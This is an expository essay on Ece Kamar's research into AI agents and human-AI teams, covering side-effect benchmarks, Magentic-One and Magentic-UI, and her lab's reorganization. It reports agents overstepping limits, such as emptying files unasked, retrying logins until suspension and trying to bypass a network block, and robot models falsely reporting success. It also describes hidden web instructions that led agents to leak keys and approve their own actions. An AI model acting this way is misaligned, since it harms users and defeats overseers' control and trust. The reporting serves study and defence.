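Agents built on language models have made side effects a practical problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 harmless-looking tasks. In one, the agent had to write a script that appended one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent did this by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm being tested for. These figures don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues reworded tasks until an earlier agent caused harm and then kept the best examples.

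*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates for office work. Eleven models did 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two had the same subject. The models should have asked which one the user meant, as their instructions told them to. On unambiguous tasks, which also contained deliberate traps, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

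Incomplete knowledge explains these failures less well than it explains the dirty rug. The coding agent could represent the file, since it wrote the command that emptied it. It needed a limit on what it was allowed to change. The list of authorized changes in the office test provides such a limit, much like the constrained methods in the survey, but somebody has to write the list, and ordinary users rarely do.

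Magentic-UI, a later agent from Kamar's lab, asks users to approve actions, which helps only if they can recognize a bad one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Where the reports showed when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately and 10% only later. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

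### When a better model makes the team worse

Kamar had already studied how people catch AI errors in simpler settings, where a model recommends an answer and a person decides. People learn from experience when to trust such a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of this problem. The *compatibility* of an update is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps:

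compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but the new model gets 10 of the original 80 wrong. Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. A user has learned to overrule the old model in exactly the 20 cases it gets wrong, and always decides those correctly, so the two together are right every time. If the user keeps the same habits after the update, they will accept 10 new errors, and the team's accuracy will fall from 100% to 90% even though the model's has risen from 80% to 90%.

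Bansal and colleagues found that standard training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty during retraining for errors that the old model didn't make. A developer can adjust this penalty to balance accuracy and compatibility, and on some datasets can improve accuracy while keeping more of the old model's correct answers. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), which Kamar co-wrote, adapts the penalty to individual users, because an error matters more to someone who often encounters that kind of case. In one set of tests, this improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely between users.

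### Explanations and complementary performance

Explanations seem a natural way to help people know when to distrust a model. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but almost all of those studies used a model that was more accurate alone than with a person's help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone was right 87% of the time.

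In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), again including Kamar, set a higher standard called *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% for both kinds of review and 65% for the logic questions. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus only if their accuracy was above 90%, so they could not earn it by simply copying the AI.

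One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which either highlighted the words behind the AI's answer or gave a short argument for it. Some explanations also supported the second most likely answer, and an "adaptive" version did so only when the AI's confidence was low. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

Every team was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. No type of explanation, even one written by a human expert, significantly improved accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right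 or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

The benefit of the AI's help also depended on how much its errors overlapped with people's. On the book reviews, people already found most of the AI's correct answers easy, so its help improved their accuracy by only 2.2%, against 20.1% on the logic questions. Relying on the AI's confidence was also fairly safe in the review tests. Only one of its eight errors on each set of reviews was among its 25 most confident answers, so participants saw very few of the unknown unknowns that Kamar had studied in 2017. The tasks needed no expertise, and the researchers caution that experts such as doctors might respond differently.

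Later evidence suggests that complementary performance is unusual. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did relatively well when the person was initially better than the AI, but human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was better. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern with newer systems. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better partner, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis. Results varied widely between studies, so the average doesn't rule out good teams, but it suggests that the 2020 result depended on matching the AI's accuracy to people's, which becomes harder as AI improves.

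*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 re-analysis of the same experiments, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It suggests that teams do better when people receive explanations and also find out whether each decision was right. The participants judging reviews in the 2020 study had both, since they learned the correct answer after every example, but explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score.

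## AI agents and their reliability, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, Kamar said in a Microsoft Research podcast interview that people should distinguish a model from a system. A model turns inputs into outputs and has no purpose of its own, whereas people build a system for a reason. She cared most about the system made up of the AI and its user. She wanted agents that know their users' goals, act for them and learn from the results, with "the human in the driver's seat". GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, still fell short because it knew little about the developer and didn't learn from feedback.

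Her lab, AI Frontiers, became known for agents built on language models, though not all of them are her own work. She is one of 19 authors on the Magentic-One paper, where she is also one of four "program leads", and one of 20 on the Magentic-UI paper. Both systems are built on AutoGen, but she is not an author of the AutoGen paper. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) published it two months before the lab existed and thank her in the acknowledgements.

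### How several agents share a task

In AutoGen, an agent is anything that can receive a message and reply to it. The reply can come from a language model, a person, a program that runs code, or some mixture of these. In the simplest arrangement, an assistant agent writes code for a task and sends it to a second agent that stands in for the user. The second agent either asks the person for comments or runs the code, then sends back the comments or the output. The assistant revises its code, and the two continue until they reach a stopping condition, such as a message with an agreed closing word. With more agents, a manager picks who speaks next and passes each reply to the whole group.

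A manager that only picks the next speaker has no plan and no way of noticing that the group is stuck. Magentic-One adds both. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a team of five agents led by an Orchestrator, which plans the task, assigns steps and tracks progress. One of their examples is a request for a short slide presentation on the AI safety papers of the past month:

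1. The Orchestrator lists what the request tells it, what it must look up, what it must work out and what it can only guess. It then drafts a plan: search for abstracts, download the relevant papers, summarize them and make the slides.
2. It assigns the steps one at a time. WebSurfer, which operates a browser, finds and downloads the papers. FileSurfer opens them and extracts the content. Coder writes a program that produces the slides, and ComputerTerminal runs the program and reports any errors.
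3. Before each new step, the Orchestrator answers five questions. Is the request complete? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should go next, and with what instruction?
4. Whenever the team is looping or stuck, perhaps because WebSurfer keeps running the same failed search, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, it considers what went wrong, updates its facts and guesses, and writes a new plan. The other agents clear their memory of the conversation and start afresh.
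5. The work ends when the Orchestrator judges the request complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then gives its answer or its best guess.

### What Magentic-One could do, and what went wrong

The researchers tested the team on three benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that need several steps and tools, AssistantBench of time-consuming searches on real websites, and WebArena of tasks on copies of websites such as shops and forums. The scores are from October 2024:

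| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Magentic-One | Best other system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 6.7% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench (with partial credit) | 16.5% | 27.7% | 26.4% | not reported |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 32.8% | 57.1% | 78.2% |

Magentic-One was statistically comparable to the best systems on the first two benchmarks. It was clearly behind the leader on WebArena, and its score there may slightly overstate its ability, because it completed 35.1% of the tasks the researchers had used for debugging but 30.5% of those they had held back.

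Fourney and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time and reran GAIA's practice questions to find out which parts mattered. Replacing the Orchestrator with AutoGen's simple manager lowered performance by 31%, and removing any of the workers lowered it by between 21% and 39%. Sometimes the remaining agents compensated. When none of them could run code, FileSurfer read the program and predicted its output. The experiment shows that this team needs all its members, but not that a team beats one well-equipped agent, a comparison the paper leaves to future research.

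The logs were too long to read by hand, so the researchers had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run and sort the causes into categories. The most common problem was that agents kept trying something that wasn't working, such as repeating the same web search. The second was accepting a result without checking it, and the third was getting lost in menus and tabs. GPT-4o also powered most of the agents, so these categories are only a rough guide. But one would expect the second problem from the design, because the Orchestrator judges whether a task is complete from a conversation its own team produced. If the team has misread a page, the Orchestrator has little chance of noticing.

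Some of the agents' behaviour was risky as well as inefficient. After a configuration error stopped them logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. In other runs they recognized that a test forum wasn't Reddit and tried to go to the real site, but a network block stopped them. They accepted terms and conditions without asking anyone. In a few cases they tried to recruit human help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or a person stopped them.

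None of this required bad intentions. An agent that retries and looks for alternatives will sometimes find ones its designers never considered, so the persistence that helps it recover from small errors also makes it harder to predict. The paper recommends giving agents as little access and as much oversight as possible, and having them pause before doing anything irreversible.

### Bringing the user back in

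*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) puts that recommendation into practice by adding the user to the Magentic-One team. The Orchestrator first shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit, and does nothing until the user accepts it. During the task, the user can pause the agents at any time, take over the browser and hand it back. The Orchestrator can also give a step to the user, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

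That last rule is a matter of judgement. In the blind-spot papers, a model trained on labelled mistakes predicted when an agent should ask for help. Mozannar and colleagues had no such labels and arrived at their wording by trying the system out.

To determine when an agent needs the user's approval, developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. A button click may or may not be reversible, so a language model checks each click to determine whether it needs approval. This is a practical way to address the irreversible side effects discussed in Kamar's earlier work, but it depends on both the developers' labels and the model's judgement being right.

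The researchers first tested the interaction on 162 GAIA questions, with a second language model simulating the user. The system completed 30.3% of the questions working alone with GPT-4o, and 42.6% with help from a stronger model, o4-mini. When the helper was another copy of GPT-4o with extra information about each question, the system completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

The set-up behind the last result was generous. The extra information included a plan written by a person who had solved the question, and these plans often contained the answer. The researchers tuned the simulated user not to reveal it, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agents produced a final answer. In 18% of all tasks, the simulated user supplied the final answer itself. That could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The researchers call their results a lower bound because a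 real user can step in at any moment, but a real user also rarely has a worked solution.

Twelve people then used the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They liked editing the plan, which they did mostly to add preferences the agent couldn't have known. They wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Only five said they would like to use the system frequently, and their main complaint was that it was slow.

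Participants varied greatly in how much they checked the system's work. One read the code and every screenshot, while others looked only if the result seemed odd. Another noticed that the prices hadn't come from the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The earlier explanations study had found the same tendency to go along with an AI that was wrong. The newer study was too small to show how common this is, and it didn't measure whether the system saved anyone time.

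The safety results were better. None of the 24 attacks that the researchers designed, which included fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents, succeeded against the default settings. With the protections switched off, hidden instructions led the agent to hand over private security keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. An approval step therefore protects the user only if the agent can't reach the approve button. To prevent this, Magentic-UI runs the agents in sealed containers, with a separate browser that holds none of the user's passwords.

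### Markets of agents, and better tests

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents search, make inquiries, negotiate and pay on behalf of customers and businesses. It lets researchers measure how much both sides gain, and how easily other participants can manipulate the agents, before anyone tries this with real money. *EUREKA* (2024), also from Microsoft, presents a framework for evaluating large models and applies it to 12 of them. The framework breaks results down by type of input instead of giving a single score, because two models with the same average can fail on different types of input.

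Kamar had argued for both lines of work in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), recorded that January. She compared evaluation to headlights and said that researchers must test whole systems as well as the models inside them. She also described current systems as static, since they could talk to millions of people a day without improving. She said there "cannot be any camps" for stopping AI or going as fast as possible, only the work of building it responsibly.

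### Kamar's case for human control

Her fullest statement on agents is a December 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*. She said the best systems could reliably do about 30% to 35% of the tasks in her lab's tests, compared with around 85% for a person. In her view, unless agents become almost perfect, people must be able to understand, check and correct what they do, and agents must not be able to override that control. She also thought agents would need memory to earn people's trust, as a colleague does by taking their feedback into account next time.

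The demand for human control follows from the numbers, but the condition attached to it is weaker than the position in the Magentic-UI paper, which she co-authored seven months later. That paper argues that people will remain essential even when agents are more capable and reliable, because people have to settle ambiguities and decide what they want. This seems the better argument. Even an agent that never made a mistake would need its user to say which of two acceptable flights they preferred, and the participants who edited their plans were mostly supplying this kind of information.

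Her lab has done less to test the claim about memory. Magentic-One retained nothing between tasks, so it had to work out how to find a user's profile on the same website each time. Magentic-UI can save a successful plan and reuse it, but it doesn't store a user's preferences, and the one-hour study did not include memory.

Kamar didn't name the benchmarks behind her figures, but they are probably GAIA and WebArena. The version of Magentic-One that ran entirely on GPT-4o scored 32.3% and 32.8% on them, and the two human scores, 92% and 78.2%, average 85%. If so, "reliably" overstates what the figures show, because the benchmarks measure whether a system completed each task, not whether it would do so every time.

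The figures are now out of date. By July 2025, the top GAIA entry had reached 80%, according to the Magentic-UI paper. Kamar had predicted that advances in memory and learning would start to close the gap within a year. The gap did close quickly, but the top entry's developers had published nothing about how it worked, so its score doesn't show whether she was right about the reason.

### Do better models make orchestration unnecessary?

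The rise may also have come from better models. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, scored 12.3% on GAIA with GPT-4o and 62.2% with the later model o3. If the model was the main difference, it raised the score far more than any orchestrator had with GPT-4o. A model that can plan, detect when an approach is failing and try another has less need for a second program to prompt it with five questions. Orchestration can also be slow and expensive. Magentic-One needed dozens of model calls for most problems, which could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars per task, and it compared less well with its rivals on easy tasks than on hard ones.

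Kamar accepted part of this in the Tech Brew interview, saying that models such as OpenAI's o1 could now do some of the reasoning that had previously required several agents. But she expected multi-agent systems to remain in use because organizations were creating lasting agents to represent particular skills and expertise, and something would have to coordinate them. She also thought that small specialized models could do many jobs more cheaply than one general-purpose model.

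This reply is reasonable, but it supports a different claim. In January 2024 Kamar had recommended orchestration for tasks that even the best single model couldn't do reliably. By December her argument was mainly about how organizations divide up work, and it would hold even if one model could do every part. A hospital and an airline will want separate agents with separate access to data, however capable the underlying model is. The performance argument still has some support, since one of the leading GAIA entries in July 2025, at 77%, combined four different models. But the comparison with Operator suggests that a developer choosing between a better model and a better orchestrator should usually start with the model.

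### Does reliability still lag?

A benchmark that records only whether a system completed a task doesn't measure how consistently it performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests consistency more directly, using elementary tasks with text and images that people solve easily. Earlier studies often gave a model several tries and counted a success if any was right. This test instead groups its prompts in families of four and measures whether a model gets all four right, so a single lucky guess isn't enough.

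This standard is much stricter. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent prompts will get all four right about 89% of the time. An agent with the same accuracy on each of 50 independent steps would get every step right only 22% of the time. It could still complete more than 22% of such tasks by noticing and repairing its mistakes, which is the purpose of the Orchestrator's progress checks. A test of elementary tasks can't measure how often agents recover from their mistakes.

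The 2026 tests of side effects and robot failures are closer to what agents do in practice, and they suggest that reliability still lags. The coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* finished nearly all their tasks but often did damage along the way, and the models controlling robots in *LEAF* often reported success after failing. Both results come from cases where mistakes were especially likely or hard to see, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

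False reports of success are a concern for any design in which an agent decides when a task is finished, as Magentic-One's Orchestrator does. Agents can now do far more than Magentic-One could, but users still have reason to check results they want to rely on.

### The lab's move to Microsoft AI

In September 2026, Kamar's lab became part of Microsoft AI, a much larger division that builds the company's own models, and it no longer exists in its original form. The original lab had a single mission and coordinated projects. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped found it, estimated that it had about 50 people.

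Accounts of the move differ. In an update of 14 September, Microsoft Research wrote that the lab would pursue the same goal in its new home, and the lab's page still lists consistent, trustworthy performance among its research aims. In a blog post of 6 November, *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) declared the lab over. He described the philosophy of Microsoft AI's leaders as "scaling, and aggressively not research", meaning that they preferred to build bigger models with more data. He said he couldn't get new ideas seriously considered there, so he left. He added that every other member of the founding leadership seemed to have reached a similar conclusion.

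Langford was an unhappy participant who worked on new ways of training models, so his account may not describe how the agent researchers fared. His last remark doesn't show that Kamar, one of the lab's first leaders, has left, because he names nobody and says only how things seem. On 15 November, EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reported that Microsoft's page listed her as corporate vice president and lab director. That is the best public evidence of her position, although Microsoft had last updated the page seven weeks before Langford's post.
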